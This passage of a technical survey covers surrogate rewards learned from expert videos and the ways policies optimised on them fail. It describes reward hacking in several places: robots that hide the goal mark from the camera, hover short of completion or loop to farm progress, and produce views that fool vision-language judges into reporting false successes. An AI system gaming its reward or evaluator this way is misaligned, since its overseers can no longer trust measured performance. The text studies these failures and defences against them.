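This reward equals the cosine of the angle between the codes times the ratio of the shorter length to the longer. Identical codes give a reward of 1, and codes that point in the same direction give 0.5 if one is half as long as the other. The researchers first considered comparing the agent with the nearest of all expert codes, as Min-Dist does, but that search takes a lot of computation. Matching by time is more reasonable here than in the MetaWorld experiments because the agent and the expert start from the same state.

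The cost of using a world model appears in a bound that DeMoss and colleagues take from earlier work:

loss in true return ≤ α × R_max / (1 − γ)² + R_max × TV / (1 − γ)

Here α is the largest total variation distance between the model's predictions and what really happens next, and TV compares the expert in the real environment with the agent in the model. With γ at 0.99, R_max at 1 and TV at 0.05, the second term is 5 out of a maximum return of 100. An α of 0.001 adds another 10. Close matching inside the model therefore guarantees little about return in the real environment if the model's physics is slightly wrong and the task is long.

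DITTO learned to play Atari games from images, without practising in the real games, and did better than behavioural cloning and a version of GAIL adapted to the world model. It is not strictly imitation from observation, because the world model needs the actions in the recordings.

### When later rewards get in the way of earlier steps

*Imitation Learning from Observation with Automatic Discount Scheduling* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) uses the term *progress dependency* for tasks in which the agent has to master an early step before it can learn the later ones. Its main example is a robot arm that has to pick up a basketball and drop it into a basket. The agent quickly learned to grasp the ball when given only the beginning of the demonstration. With the full demonstration and an optimal transport reward, it swept the ball out of the camera's view and moved its empty gripper to the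 basket.

A perfect copy of the expert would still have earned more reward, but the agent's first attempts are clumsy. If it lifts the ball and then drops it or gets stuck, it matches the expert well for a short time and badly afterwards. If it sweeps the ball away, it matches less well at first, but the gripper can then follow the expert's path all the way to the basket.

Suppose an episode has 100 steps. The failed lift earns −0.1 per step for the first 20 steps and −0.5 per step after that, while the sweep earns −0.3 and then −0.2. The sweep has the higher return if the discount factor γ is close to 1, but the failed lift does if γ is low enough, because its early rewards are higher.

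| Behaviour | Return at γ = 0.99 | Return at γ = 0.85 |
|---|---|---|
| Lift the ball, then fail | −24.4 | −0.8 |
| Sweep the ball away | −14.5 | −2.0 |

Automatic Discount Scheduling (ADS) therefore starts with a low γ and raises it as the agent masters more of the demonstration. If the agent can follow the first k steps, the rule is

γ = 0.2^(1/k)

so that rewards after step k have a weight of at most 0.2. This gives a γ of about 0.85 when k is 10 and 0.98 when k is 100.

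To estimate k, the program finds the nearest expert frame for each of the agent's frames and lists their positions in the demonstration, for example 1, 2, 4, 2, 6, 5, 7. It then finds the longest increasing subsequence, which here has five numbers (1, 2, 4, 5, 7). If this length is at least 90 per cent of the length obtained by comparing two expert recordings in the same way, k goes up by one.

Liu, Dong and colleagues tested ADS on nine MetaWorld tasks, with ten videos per task and no true reward or success signal. ADS had the highest final success rate on seven tasks and learned faster than the alternatives on eight. On the ninth, locking a door, no method succeeded often. ADS also beat four fixed discount factors between 0.9 and 0.99, as well as schedules that raised γ at a preset pace, so its advantage didn't come simply from a lower γ. Adding ADS to GAIfO improved results on five of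 the nine tasks, which suggests that discriminator rewards can have the same problem.

The researchers also used the longest increasing series itself as the reward, and it performed poorly. They suspect that it ignores small differences between frames. An agent can have all its frames in the right order and still not do the task well, in which case the measure doesn't indicate how to improve.

### Learning progress from the order of frames

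Another family of surrogates estimates how much of the task the agent has completed. Expert videos provide the training labels without manual annotation, because later frames in a successful recording are usually closer to the goal.

TimeRewarder trains a network on pairs of frames from the same expert video. For frames u and v in a video of T frames, the target is

d = (v − u) / (T − 1)

In a video of 101 frames, the target is 0.5 for going from frame 21 to frame 71, −0.5 for the reverse, and 0.01 for one step forward. Training favours pairs of frames that are close together because the reward will later depend on single steps.

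The network predicts d by assigning a probability to each of 20 bins that divide the range from −1 to 1. The training target splits its weight between the two bins whose centers are nearest to d, so that the weighted average of those centers equals d. For d = 0.01, the bin just above zero gets about 0.6 and the bin just below gets 0.4. The loss is the cross-entropy, −Σ y_b ln p_b, where y_b is the target weight of bin b and p_b is the network's probability. After training, the researchers freeze the network. At each step of practice, they give it the agent's previous and current frames, convert the probabilities back into one number, and use that number as the reward.

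The reversed pairs are the only examples of things going wrong, since all the videos show successes. When Liu, Wen and colleagues removed them, performance fell sharply on basketball and on pushing a kettle with a stick, because the model treated failed grasps as partial progress. When they replaced the bins with a direct prediction of d, performance dropped by a large amount on basketball and on removing a ring from a peg. Both tasks require long preparation before a brief decisive movement, and direct prediction blurred the difference between success and near-success.

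With 100 videos per task, TimeRewarder reached almost perfect success on nine of ten MetaWorld tasks within 200,000 steps. It also did better than the environment's detailed reward on nine of the tasks. However, the agent received a bonus for true success as well as the progress reward, so these results do not come from video alone.

The method has trouble with movements that go back and forth. In one example, a hand reaches for a drawer four steps before the end of the task and passes through the same position on its way back, one step before the end. The image looks the same both times, so the model learns to predict the average, 2.5 steps from the end. Liu, Wen and colleagues suggest giving the network several recent frames instead of one.

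### Paying for the level or for the change

Even a perfect estimate of progress can produce a bad reward if the program uses it in the wrong form. The obvious reward is the current *level* of progress at each step. TimeRewarder instead rewards the *change* since the previous step. Some designs also set negative changes to zero to avoid punishing the agent for exploring. The table gives the total undiscounted reward for episodes that end when the agent completes the task.

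| Behaviour | Level | Change | Change, negatives set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finish in 20 even steps | 10.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Jump to 0.9 and hover for 100 steps | 90 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Go from 0.4 to 0.6 and back, 50 times | 50 | 0 | 10 |

Rewarding the level of progress gives a much higher return for hovering just short of the goal than for finishing. Positive discriminator rewards have the same survival bias. If the episode continued to step 100 after completion, finishing would give a return of 90.5, only slightly more than hovering.

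Setting negative changes to zero creates a different loophole. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) describes a 1998 case in which Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a simulated cyclist for approaching a goal but did not punish it for moving away, so it rode in circles.

TimeRewarder keeps negative changes in progress, but it predicts each change separately, so the rewards around a loop may not cancel exactly. If a step forward earned 0.010 and the step back lost 0.008, 500 round trips would earn as much progress reward as completing the task. Estimating progress at each frame and subtracting consecutive estimates would make the rewards cancel. Liu, Wen and colleagues tried such a variant, but it performed worse, perhaps because it was less accurate about single steps.

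Rewarding the change in estimated progress is closely related to potential-based shaping, with estimated progress as the potential Φ. In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved that adding the shaping term γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the true reward leaves the optimal policies unchanged for any Φ. They also showed that, without more knowledge of the environment, any other reward added for transitions could make a worse policy optimal. A poor progress model used in this shaping term can therefore slow learning, but it cannot change which policies are optimal.

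The guarantee holds only when the shaping terms are added to the true reward. Over an infinite horizon the shaping terms cancel except for −Φ at the starting state, so on their own they give every policy the same return. Suppose progress starts at 0 and the discount factor is 0.99. Jumping to 0.9 earns 0.99 × 0.9 = 0.891. Staying there then earns −0.009 per step, for a discounted sum of −0.891 over an infinite horizon. The total is 0, the same as the agent would get for finishing the task or for never moving. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, accordingly applies the guarantee only to methods that add to the task reward, not to those that replace it.

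Progress rewards can still work alone because they usually break one of the theorem's conditions. One way is to leave out γ and pay Φ(s′) − Φ(s). For an agent that discounts later rewards, this adds up to

(1 − γ) × [Φ(s₁) + γΦ(s₂) + γ²Φ(s₃) + …] − Φ(s₀)

which is a weighted average of the progress level, minus a constant. The agent does best by making progress early and keeping it.

*Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that the guarantee also requires Φ to be zero in every terminal state. If Φ is 1 at the goal, the discounted Φ of the last state remains in the return when the episode ends. Finishing in 20 steps then gives a return of 0.99²⁰, or about 0.82, while hovering forever still gives 0. This preference for finishing is needed when the surrogate is the only reward, but adding the same term to a true reward could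 change the best policy.

### Withholding reward when the match is doubtful

All of this assumes the progress estimate is roughly right, but a model trained only on successful attempts may give wrong estimates for failed ones. *RARM* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reduces the effect of these errors by giving no reward when the model's estimate is uncertain.

RARM, the Reference-Anchored Reward Model, needs one successful recording of each new task. Its network learns beforehand, from ordinary videos, to score how well two five-frame clips match. In training, clips from the same part of a video count as matches, while clips from other parts, from other videos or from the same part played backwards count as non-matches.

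During practice, the program compares the agent's latest clip with every clip in the reference recording. It uses the position of the best match to estimate progress, so the agent can move faster or slower than the expert. The agent receives a reward of 1 if the match exceeds a confidence threshold and the progress is higher than at any earlier point in the episode, and 0 otherwise. The researchers set the threshold by comparing the reference recording with itself.

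Under this rule, the agent gains nothing by shuttling, since it can earn each level of progress only once. But it also isn't penalized for dropping the ball after lifting it, because the reward is never negative. Another weakness is that every advance earns 1, whether small or large, so an agent that passes through 20 levels earns 20 and one that finds a shortcut to the last level earns 1. The experiments added a signal for true success, which would partly offset both problems.

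Yang, Wang and colleagues illustrate the effect of the threshold with one successful and one failed attempt to fold cloth. For every model, they gave a reward of 1 each time its progress estimate reached a new maximum. With RARM, the failure received half as much reward as the success. With four other progress models, it received between 82 and 97 per cent as much. When the researchers removed RARM's threshold, the failure received about 1.89 times as much as the success. A single pair of attempts is weak evidence, but removing the threshold also lowered success rates in training on the two tasks where they tried it. Making the threshold too strict lowered success rates too, because it blocked rewards for real progress.

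Across nine simulated tasks, RARM had the best overall success rate of the rewards compared. The researchers also used it to improve a pretrained policy on a real robot. After 30 practice attempts, the policy picked up an eraser in 17 of 30 trials, against 9 with a plain success reward. For passing an object between two arms, the figures were 14 and 5.

### Asking a vision-language model whether the task is done

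Without any training on the task, a vision-language model can judge from a video of the attempt and a text instruction whether the robot has succeeded. These models often report success too early, for instance when the robot has picked up an object but not yet placed it. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026) trained a policy on rewards from such a model, and the policy collected more and more reward without ever completing the task.

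Their remedy, Demo2Reward, leaves the model alone and rewrites the instruction. It cuts each demonstration into clips that all start at the beginning and stop at different points, and a person labels which of them show success. A second vision-language model sees a demonstration, the current instruction and some of the judge's mistakes, and proposes a new instruction. Demo2Reward keeps the proposal if it improves

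true negative rate + 0.01 × true positive rate

where the first rate is the share of unfinished clips that the judge correctly rejects, and the second is the share of successful clips that it accepts. The process runs for 100 rounds, starts over several times, and ends by choosing the best instruction found. The figures below are for picking up a can and placing it, with three demonstrations.

| | Original instruction | After Demo2Reward |
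|---|---|---|
| Unfinished clips judged successful | 26.1% | 0% |
| Successful clips judged successful | 100% | 68.8% |
| Objective | 0.749 | 1.007 |

Missing almost a third of the successes is a reasonable tradeoff, because a missed success only delays learning, whereas a false one reinforces the wrong behaviour. But under this weighting, an instruction that made the judge always answer no would score 1.000, only 0.007 less than the chosen one. Gumbsch and colleagues restart the search partly because it rarely recovers once it finds such an instruction.

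The best instructions describe what success looks like and specify which details to ignore. Some describe the scene incorrectly. One describes a blue stick as red, apparently because that is closer to how the model perceives it, and this improves the judge's performance.

Policies trained with the new instructions outperformed those trained with the original ones by up to 40 per cent on four MetaWorld tasks. When a real robot had to put a lid on a pot, Demo2Reward did about as well as a hand-written test for success. The learners in these experiments also had the demonstrators' actions, so the results don't show how far such a judge could guide an agent that has only video.

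The false positive rate of zero also comes from the same demonstrations Demo2Reward used to choose the instruction. Every rejected clip is the beginning of an attempt that later succeeded. None shows the mistakes a learning robot is likely to make, such as a can landing beside its target or a lid resting crookedly on the pot.

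## Why agreement on recorded behaviour can fail once a policy is optimised

A surrogate reward that scores every recording correctly can still mislead an agent, because training changes the behaviour that the surrogate has to score.

### Three faults behind the same failure

Suppose a robot arm has to push a block onto a mark on a table while a camera films from above. After training, the surrogate return is high, but the block is far from the mark. At least three faults could explain this.

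The surrogate may rank policies wrongly even on the recorded attempts. If it measures how close the gripper is to the mark, an attempt where the gripper reaches the mark without the block scores higher than one where the block stops just short. Comparing the scores with the outcomes would reveal this error.

A surrogate can also be right on the recordings and wrong elsewhere. Suppose it measures how much of the mark is hidden from the camera. In every recording only the block covers the mark, so the score is accurate. But the trained robot hides the mark by holding its gripper under the camera. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) mentions a similar real case in which a robot placed itself between the camera and the object it was supposed to grasp.

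A policy trained in a world model can fail even with a perfect reward. Suppose the surrogate measures the block's position exactly, but the world model wrongly predicts that a hard blow to one corner sends the block straight to the mark. The policy learns to hit that corner hard, and the real block spins off the table.

The gripper-distance and hidden-mark surrogates are both cases of reward misspecification, because they rank some policies differently from the true reward. Reward exploitation occurs if training then finds those policies. A misspecified reward can go unexploited, for example if the robot never happens to hold its gripper over the mark.

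A learner can detect errors in the world model's dynamics without the true reward. It can run the policy on the real robot, compute the same surrogate reward on the real frames, and compare the total with the world model's prediction. A total far below the prediction suggests that the world model is wrong, though the surrogate may also be wrong.

### High correlation on the recordings

Correlating a surrogate with the true reward on recorded attempts is a natural check, but it cannot guarantee that a policy optimised on the surrogate will earn a high true reward. Reinforcement learning searches for the behaviour that the surrogate scores highest. That behaviour may be missing from the recordings, and the correlation is no evidence about behaviour outside them.

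The table gives invented scores for the surrogate that measures how much of the mark the camera cannot see.

| Attempt | Surrogate return | True return |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded: block untouched | 4 | 0 |
| Recorded: block a quarter of the way | 30 | 25 |
| Recorded: block halfway | 48 | 50 |
| Recorded: block three quarters of the way | 78 | 75 |
| Recorded: expert | 90 | 100 |
| Not recorded: gripper held over the mark | 95 | 0 |

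The surrogate and true rewards have a correlation of 0.99 across the five recorded attempts. However, holding the gripper over the mark gets a higher surrogate reward than the expert but no true reward, and a policy that maximises the surrogate will do this.

Recording a few failures may not expose the problem. With 200 attempts of each recorded kind and only one of the gripper trick, the correlation would still be 0.99. A rare error barely changes an average over the recordings, but optimisation can make the rare behaviour common. Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2024) prove a general version of this in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*. For a given data distribution, a low enough average error in the learned reward guarantees low regret. But however small the error, some realistic data distributions still allow high regret.

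A reward may even fail for a second agent after working for the first. The new agent may explore in a different order and run into errors in the reward that the first agent never met. McKinney, Duan and colleagues study these relearning failures, in which a finished reward model is used to train a new policy from scratch, in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*. They note that earlier work had mostly measured the performance of agents trained alongside their reward models.

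### What accuracy on the data does guarantee

The best reply to this argument is a regret bound, which limits how much return the trained policy can lose. Park and Yang (2022), in *Model-based Offline Imitation Learning with Non-expert Data*, prove one for a learner that cannot practise in the real environment. The learner fits a world model to recorded behaviour and a reward model to true-reward labels on the same recordings. It then adopts the policy with the highest predicted return. Its loss satisfies

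J(expert) − J(learner) ≤ 2C × ε_T / (1 − γ)² + 2C × ε_r / (1 − γ)

where the true reward is at most 1 per step and

- ε_r is the average absolute difference between the learned and the true reward, over the state-action pairs in the recordings;
- ε_T is the average error of the world model on the same pairs, found by adding up the absolute differences between the predicted and true probabilities of every next state;
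- C measures coverage: it is the largest ratio between how often a policy open to the learner visits some state-action pair and how often that pair occurs in the recordings.

If the world model is perfect (ε_T = 0), γ is 0.99 and the average reward error ε_r is 0.01, the loss is at most 2 out of a possible 100 when C is 1. When C is 50, the bound rises to 100, so it excludes no possible loss.

The bound uses C to convert an average over the recordings into an average over the new policy's behaviour. Suppose the gripper covers the mark in one recorded step out of 1,000, and the learned reward is wrong by 1 in that step and exact everywhere else. The average error over the recordings, ε_r, is 0.001. A policy that covers the mark half the time visits that step 500 times as often, so its average error is 0.5 per step. If the recordings never contain the step, the ratio is infinite and the bound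 doesn't limit the policy's error.

C is a maximum over all available policies, so it stays the same during training. But the current policy's own ratio grows as the policy spends more time on whatever scores well.

The bound therefore counters the argument only when the recordings cover everything the policy might do. Expert videos are close to the worst case because they omit nearly everything an expert avoids. A learner with only videos also cannot measure ε_r, because doing so requires the true reward. The bound can also be far too pessimistic. For example, a surrogate equal to half the true reward has a large ε_r but still leads to the best policy.

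### Policies that exploit the world model

As in DITTO's bound, errors in the dynamics are multiplied by an extra factor of 1 / (1 − γ). Park and Yang conclude that an accurate model and good coverage matter more than an accurate reward in this setting.

Their experiments replaced reward labels with a discriminator and a few expert demonstrations that included actions. The world model also learned from recordings of a weaker agent that reached about half the expert's return. The policy then trained in the model on imagined episodes of ten steps, and the researchers varied where these episodes began. In the table, 0 is the score of a random policy and 1 is the expert's.

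| Imagined episodes start from | Hopper | HalfCheetah | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|
| The weaker agent's recordings | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| The expert's demonstrations | 0.36 | 0.41 | 0.48 |
| The start of the task | 0.21 | 0.32 | 0.18 |
| Arbitrary states | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.12 |

The policy did best when it started where the model had the most data. Park and Yang attribute this to the model's poor accuracy elsewhere, which made training unstable. The short episodes probably contributed too. With only ten steps per episode, a policy that always begins at the start of the task is never trained on the later parts, even if the model is perfect.

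To discourage the policy from visiting states where the model was unreliable, the researchers also subtracted a penalty from the reward. Seven networks predicted each next state along with their uncertainty, and the penalty was a multiple of the largest uncertainty. This helps only if the estimated uncertainty is high where the model is wrong.

### When a surrogate is safe to optimise without limit

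None of these precautions would be necessary if increasing the surrogate return could never reduce the true return. Skalse and colleagues call two reward functions *hackable* if there are two policies π and π′ that they rank in strictly opposite orders:

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

The surrogate and true rewards are *unhackable* if they never rank two policies in opposite orders. A tie under one reward does not count as a reversal, so an unhackable surrogate could in principle be a simplified version of the true reward.

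However, Skalse and colleagues prove that such simplifications fail once policies may choose actions at random. Over the set of all policies, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank every policy identically or if one of them gives every policy the same return. The same result holds when the set is restricted to policies that are nearly optimal under the surrogate, or to policies that are nearly deterministic.

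Their example of a cleaning robot shows why. The true reward is 1 for each of three rooms that the robot cleans, but the surrogate counts only the attic and the bedroom. If the robot must choose a fixed set of rooms, the two rewards are unhackable, because leaving out the kitchen creates ties but never reverses the order of two policies. If the robot can randomise, the order can reverse. Cleaning only the attic earns a surrogate return of 1 and a true return of 1, while always cleaning the kitchen, and the attic half the time, earns a surrogate return of 0.5 and a true return of 1.5.

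For any finite set of policies that don't all behave alike, there is an unhackable surrogate that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward. This guarantee is little help when training adjusts action probabilities continuously.

Many rewards fit the same demonstrations, so a surrogate learned from video is very unlikely to rank all policies correctly. Skalse and colleagues consider learned rewards in general "almost certainly hackable", but they acknowledge that their definition is strict. A reward is hackable if it reverses the true order of even one pair of policies, including policies that training would never reach. The definition also treats an excellent behaviour with a low surrogate score the same as a useless behaviour with a high one, although training is much more likely to find the useless one. A hackable reward can therefore be harmless in practice, depending on how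 far training moves the policy and in which direction.

### Keeping the policy close to known behaviour

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, propose a less demanding definition. They start from a *base policy*, an ordinary way of doing the task, and call a surrogate a correlated proxy if it correlates positively with the true reward over the states and actions the base policy visits. Hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the surrogate earns less true reward than the base policy.

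In one simulation, the agent controls a few cars among human drivers. The true reward is higher when total commuting time is lower, and the surrogate is average speed. The two agree well in ordinary driving. But when the agent maximised average speed, its cars blocked the on-ramps, so traffic on the motorway flowed freely while drivers on the ramps waited indefinitely.

Laidlaw and colleagues prove that, for a surrogate with correlation r,

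gain in R ≥ (1 / r) × [gain in R̂ − √((1 − r²) × χ²)]

Each gain is the policy's average reward per step minus the base policy's, in standard deviations of that reward under the base policy. The *chi-squared divergence*, χ², measures how far the policy has moved from the base policy. It is how often the new policy visits a state-action pair divided by how often the base policy does, averaged over the new policy's visits, minus 1. A few extreme ratios raise this average less than they raise C in Park and Yang's bound, which is a maximum of the same kind of ratio.

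Suppose the correlation r is 0.9 and the policy has raised the surrogate by one standard deviation. The formula then guarantees some improvement in the true reward as long as χ² is below about 5.3. A policy that keeps only a share p of the base policy's behaviour, in the same proportions, has a χ² of 1/p − 1, so the guarantee holds as long as p is above about 16 per cent, or about 2 per cent if r is 0.99. If the policy does anything that the base policy never does, χ² is infinite and there is no guarantee, whatever the correlation.

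In practice, the method subtracts a penalty based on the χ² divergence from the surrogate reward and uses a discriminator to estimate that divergence. The table gives median true returns in four simulations, where higher is better. The pandemic agent sets lockdown rules, the glucose agent gives insulin, and the tomato agent waters plants in a small grid.

| Training | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Glucose (thousands) | Tomatoes |
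|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 5.86 |
| Surrogate alone | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 2.35 |
| Surrogate with penalty | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 9.17 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | 8.54 |

The penalty prevented hacking in all four tasks, although it recovered little of the possible improvement in the pandemic task. However, Laidlaw and colleagues report results for the best penalty strength they tried, and they needed the true reward to tell which was best. A learner with only videos does not have the true reward. The theory suggests a strength, but that strength depends on r, which the learner does not know either.

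Penalising changes in the agent's actions, but not in the states they lead to, was less reliable. In the glucose task, a policy that usually gave slightly less insulin than the base policy looked very similar at each step, but over time it moved the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range.

The base policy also determines how strict the definition is. If the base is the expert, any optimised policy that performs worse than the expert counts as hacking. If the base is a random policy, a robot that exploits the surrogate but occasionally moves the block by accident might not count as hacking. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) adopts the same definition and proves that its repaired reward is not hackable, meaning that the best policy under the repaired reward is at least as good as the reference policy. This is reassuring only if the reference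 policy is good.

### Stopping before the true return falls

Another option is to stop training before the policy has moved too far. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) gives a geometric explanation of why the true return often rises and then falls during training.

Suppose the policies differ only in how often they visit two places, A and B. The true reward is 1 for each visit to A, and the surrogate is 1 for each visit to either place. The agent has time to increase both kinds of visit until it makes 4 of each. After that, it must give up 1 visit to A for every 2 extra visits to B. Moving to 3 visits to A and 6 to B raises the surrogate return from 8 to 9 and lowers the true return from 4 to 3.

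Treating the rewards and the change in visits as vectors gives a rule for when to stop training. Let θ be the largest possible angle between the surrogate and the true reward, and φ the angle between the surrogate and the change in visits. The angle between the change in visits and the true reward is then at most θ + φ, so the true return keeps rising as long as this sum is below 90 degrees. In the example, θ is 45 degrees. While both kinds of visit increase equally, φ is 0, so training can continue. Once the agent starts giving up visits to A, φ is about 72 degrees and the sum is about 117 degrees, so training should stop.

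Karwowski and colleagues prove that early stopping of this kind avoids the fall in true return. But it requires a value for θ, which can't be determined from expert videos. If θ is set too high, training stops when the true return could still have improved.

In small simulated environments with randomly generated rewards, the true return dropped under heavy optimisation in 19.3 per cent of experiments. This supports the point that a hackable reward often does no harm, though the figure isn't an estimate for video-based surrogates, whose errors are hardly random.

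### Robots that fool video judges

In *SOLE-R1*, Schroeder, Weng and colleagues (2026) trained robots with a video judge as their only source of reward. The judge, SOLE-R1, is a vision-language model that looks at recent frames, writes a short explanation of what has changed, and estimates progress on a scale from −100 to 100. This estimate is the reward. The robots began with random movements and received no demonstrations or success signals.

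Schroeder and colleagues define reward hacking as high perceived success combined with low true success. Perceived success is the highest progress the judge predicts in each attempt, averaged over attempts. True success is calculated the same way from the environment's reward. If both are low, they call the failure *signal-limited*, because the judge correctly rates the attempts as unsuccessful but doesn't give the robot enough guidance to improve.

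Robots trained with SOLE-R1 succeeded at least half the time on 24 of 40 simulated and real tasks. With GPT-5 as the judge they did so on 7, and with Gemini on 5. Robots trained with the general-purpose models failed mainly through reward hacking, while failures with SOLE-R1 were more often signal-limited. The researchers also reviewed 100 attempts by hand and assigned each failure to one main error.

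| Main error | SOLE-R1 | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Pro | Gemini Robotics-ER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed a brief contact or change | 34% | 14% | 17% | 19% |
| Could not see the object's state clearly | 29% | 11% | 13% | 15% |
| Relied on appearances that resemble success | 15% | 18% | 20% | 21% |
| Reported a success that had not happened | 9% | 42% | 38% | 35% |
| Other | 13% | 15% | 12% | 10% |

These percentages are shares of failures, not rates of hacking. The 100 attempts covered all the methods, so each column rests on a small number of cases, but the difference in false successes is still large. The general-purpose models sometimes mistook a hidden object for a lifted one, or a nearby gripper for a firm grasp, and the robots learned to produce views that caused these errors. The models' makers have since released newer ones, which may be harder to fool.

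SOLE-R1's normal training data include failed attempts, which the researchers made by inserting random actions into simulated demonstrations. In one ablation, they trained the judge without these attempts. Hacking increased substantially, and robots learned to hover near an object or line up with it without completing the task, even though the training data still contained expert videos with sections played backwards. TimeRewarder's reversed pairs of frames also leave out failed attempts, since a reversed success never shows a gripper closing on empty air.

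### Testing a reward before training on it

Testing a reward by training a policy on it takes a lot of computation, and a bad result may be due to the learning algorithm rather than the reward. The 2026 conference paper *Reward Model Evaluation via Automatically-Ranked Policy Alignment*, by Wang, Ou and colleagues, proposes a test called the Policy Preference Alignment Coefficient (PPAC), which requires neither reinforcement learning on the candidate reward nor access to the true one.

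PPAC starts from pairs of recordings, one better and one worse, that begin in the same state. It assumes that the better ones come from an optimal expert. It clones the worse behaviour to get a starting policy and uses the expert's recordings to estimate Q(s, a), the return from taking action a in state s and then following the expert. It then moves the policy towards the expert in small steps:

new probability of a ∝ old probability of a × exp(Q(s, a) / α)

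where a larger α makes each step smaller. The result is a series of policies that should run from worst to best. The program lets each policy act in the environment, adds up the candidate reward, and checks whether the totals put the policies in the same order. Its measure of agreement is Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for the same order and −1 for the reverse.

If a learned reward ranks five policies correctly except for swapping either the best two or the worst two, its ranking has a Spearman correlation of 0.9 with the true ranking. Swapping the best two is more serious, because training favours the behaviour that the learned reward ranks highest.

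Exact updates don't seem to raise the true return in every case, although Wang and colleagues state that they do. Suppose a robot can put a can down at once for a reward of 0.5, or carry it to a shelf, where a correct placement earns 1 and a mistake earns 0. The expert always succeeds at the shelf. The starting policy goes there 10 per cent of the time and places the can correctly in 1 per cent of those cases, so its expected return is 0.451. One update with α = 1 raises these figures to about 15.5 and 2.7 per cent, but the return falls to 0.427 because the robot has begun to copy the expert's choice of the shelf before learning to place the can. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, on a gridworld and a continuous control task, the true returns did rise consistently, and PPAC was a better measure of reward quality than existing ones.

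PPAC can detect a reward that misranks the policies between the poor recordings and the expert, but it cannot detect an exploit that none of those policies uses. In the block-pushing example, the policies might range from leaving the block untouched to pushing it all the way. The surrogate that measures how much of the mark is hidden from the camera would rank them perfectly and score 1, because none of them holds its gripper over the mark, but it would still fail in training. PPAC also needs recorded actions, both to clone the worse behaviour and to estimate Q, so researchers cannot apply it as it stands to videos without action labels.

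## What happens when the surrogate is reweighted, removed or replaced

Training a policy on a surrogate can uncover exploits that a test on a fixed set of policies misses. To find out what the surrogate contributed, researchers can repeat the training with one change. They can reweight the surrogate relative to the learner's other training signals, remove it, or replace it with the true reward.

If removing the surrogate makes no difference, the other signals were sufficient on that task, but the surrogate may still be a good one. If the true reward does better, the surrogate was limiting this particular learner, but it might not limit a different one. *Overcoming Knowledge Barriers* reweights, removes and replaces the surrogate in one method. Zhang and colleagues called the method AIME-v2 in the 2024 version and renamed it AIME-NoB in the 2025 journal version. The settings and results below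 come from the 2024 version.

### A learner with two training signals

The method extends *Action Inference by Maximising Evidence*, or AIME, which uses a world model to infer the expert's actions. The model first learns what a robot's actions do from recordings of an agent that explored for 2 million steps without any task. It keeps a hidden state and estimates it twice at each step, once from only the previous state and the action, and once from those plus the new image.

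In a demonstration the actions are missing, so the policy supplies them. Training then adjusts the policy to maximise

Σ [ln p(image | state) − KL(estimate with the image ‖ estimate without it)]

which is a lower bound on the log-probability of the video, given those actions. If the expert's cart moves left but the policy pushes right, the model expects the cart further to the right than the next image shows. The two estimates disagree and the bound falls. The policy improves until its pushes explain what happens in the video.

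Zhang and colleagues measured two weaknesses of AIME by also cloning the expert's true actions inside the same world model. The performance gap between AIME and this clone comes from wrongly inferred actions, and the gap between the clone and the expert comes from having too few demonstrations.

Practice in the environment reduces the first gap, because the world model can learn from the new recordings. But the model easily overfits when there are only a few new recordings, and the policy depends on the model's likelihoods. The researchers therefore drew half of every training batch from the original recordings. Without the original recordings, the policy did not improve on walker-run, where a two-legged robot has to run, until enough new recordings had accumulated.

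The surrogate is the remedy for the second gap, because it can also score situations that the demonstrations don't cover. The full objective is

imitation term + β × V

where the imitation term is the bound above and V is the value of the policy under the surrogate. To estimate V, the program starts from states the agent has visited, imagines 15 steps in the world model, and adds up the discounted surrogate rewards it predicts, plus an estimate of what follows. The weight β is normally 0.1. (In VIPER, β was the weight of the exploration bonus. Here it balances the surrogate against imitation.)

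The surrogate is a simplified form of VIPER's. A function called symlog compresses the log-likelihood of each frame:

symlog(x) = sign(x) × ln(1 + |x|)

Compression keeps large log-likelihoods from dominating and preserves the ranking of individual frames, but it can change the ranking of whole episodes. Suppose one episode has two frames at −10 and −1,000 nats, and another has two at −300. The second has the higher total before compression (−600 against −1,010), but the first has the higher total afterward (−9.3 against −11.4). The method also omits VIPER's exploration bonus, on the grounds that the imitation term already guides exploration, and keeps only a very small reward for random actions. So the argument that VIPER matches the expert's whole distribution of videos no longer applies, and the agent can be expected to favor highly predictable scenes.

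### How the full method performed

The main experiments covered nine *dm_control* tasks with 10 demonstrations each and six MetaWorld tasks with 50 each. MetaWorld episodes are shorter, so the two kinds of task had roughly equal amounts of video. The researchers trained each method three times per task.

On seven of the nine *dm_control* tasks, AIME-NoB learned much faster than PatchAIL, a discriminator method for images. It typically reached expert performance within 200,000 steps. On walker-run it came close to the expert with only five demonstrations, and it did better than cloning the expert's true actions. On this task, combining practice with a surrogate evidently helped more than knowing the actions.

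On MetaWorld, PatchAIL failed completely and AIME-NoB improved on AIME in every task. The experiments used two pretrained world models. One was trained on early, mostly unsuccessful attempts at all 50 benchmark tasks, and the other on more skilled behaviour in 39 easier ones. AIME without practice did worse with the second model on the harder tasks, which involved an object absent from that model's training data. With practice, the two models performed about equally well.

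AIME-NoB made little progress on two tasks, cartpole-swingup and quadruped-run. Cheetah-run was also among its weaker results.

### Changing one signal at a time

The table shows which signals each variant used. All of them practised in the environment.

| Variant | Imitation term | Reward behind V | Where the researchers tried it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | yes | surrogate | all 15 tasks |
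| β = 0 | yes | none | walker-run |
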